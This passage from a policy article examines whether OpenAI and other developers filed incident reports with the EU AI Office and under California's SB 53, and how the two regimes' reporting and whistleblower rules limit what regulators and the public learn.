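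The record for OpenAI's earlier incidents is less reassuring. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, although it was in contact with the Commission about it. News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. ABC Color reported on 7 September that a spokesman had confirmed the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported that case. The spokesman would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have filed it late, or the two outlets may have understood his answer differently.

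Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If so, the AI Office will tend to learn about attacks that succeed but not about the near misses before them, unless a later report describes the pattern. Learning of the near misses in May would have been more useful for identifying risks than a report in July.

There is no publicly known report to the AI Office about the Grok images or psychological harm. The Code's reporting rules could cover both, since they extend to serious mental harm and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

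No critical safety incident report to California is publicly known either. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows that the California Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so developers could have filed some without the public knowing. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

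The annual summary will combine incidents and remove names, so it may show how many reports the office reviewed without revealing which dangers each developer had missed. SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to publish a separate anonymised annual summary of reports from employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees are well placed to know which hazards their company considered and dropped, but the law protects their reports only if they concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53. An employee who reported a concern about emotional reliance would need protection from a source outside SB 53.
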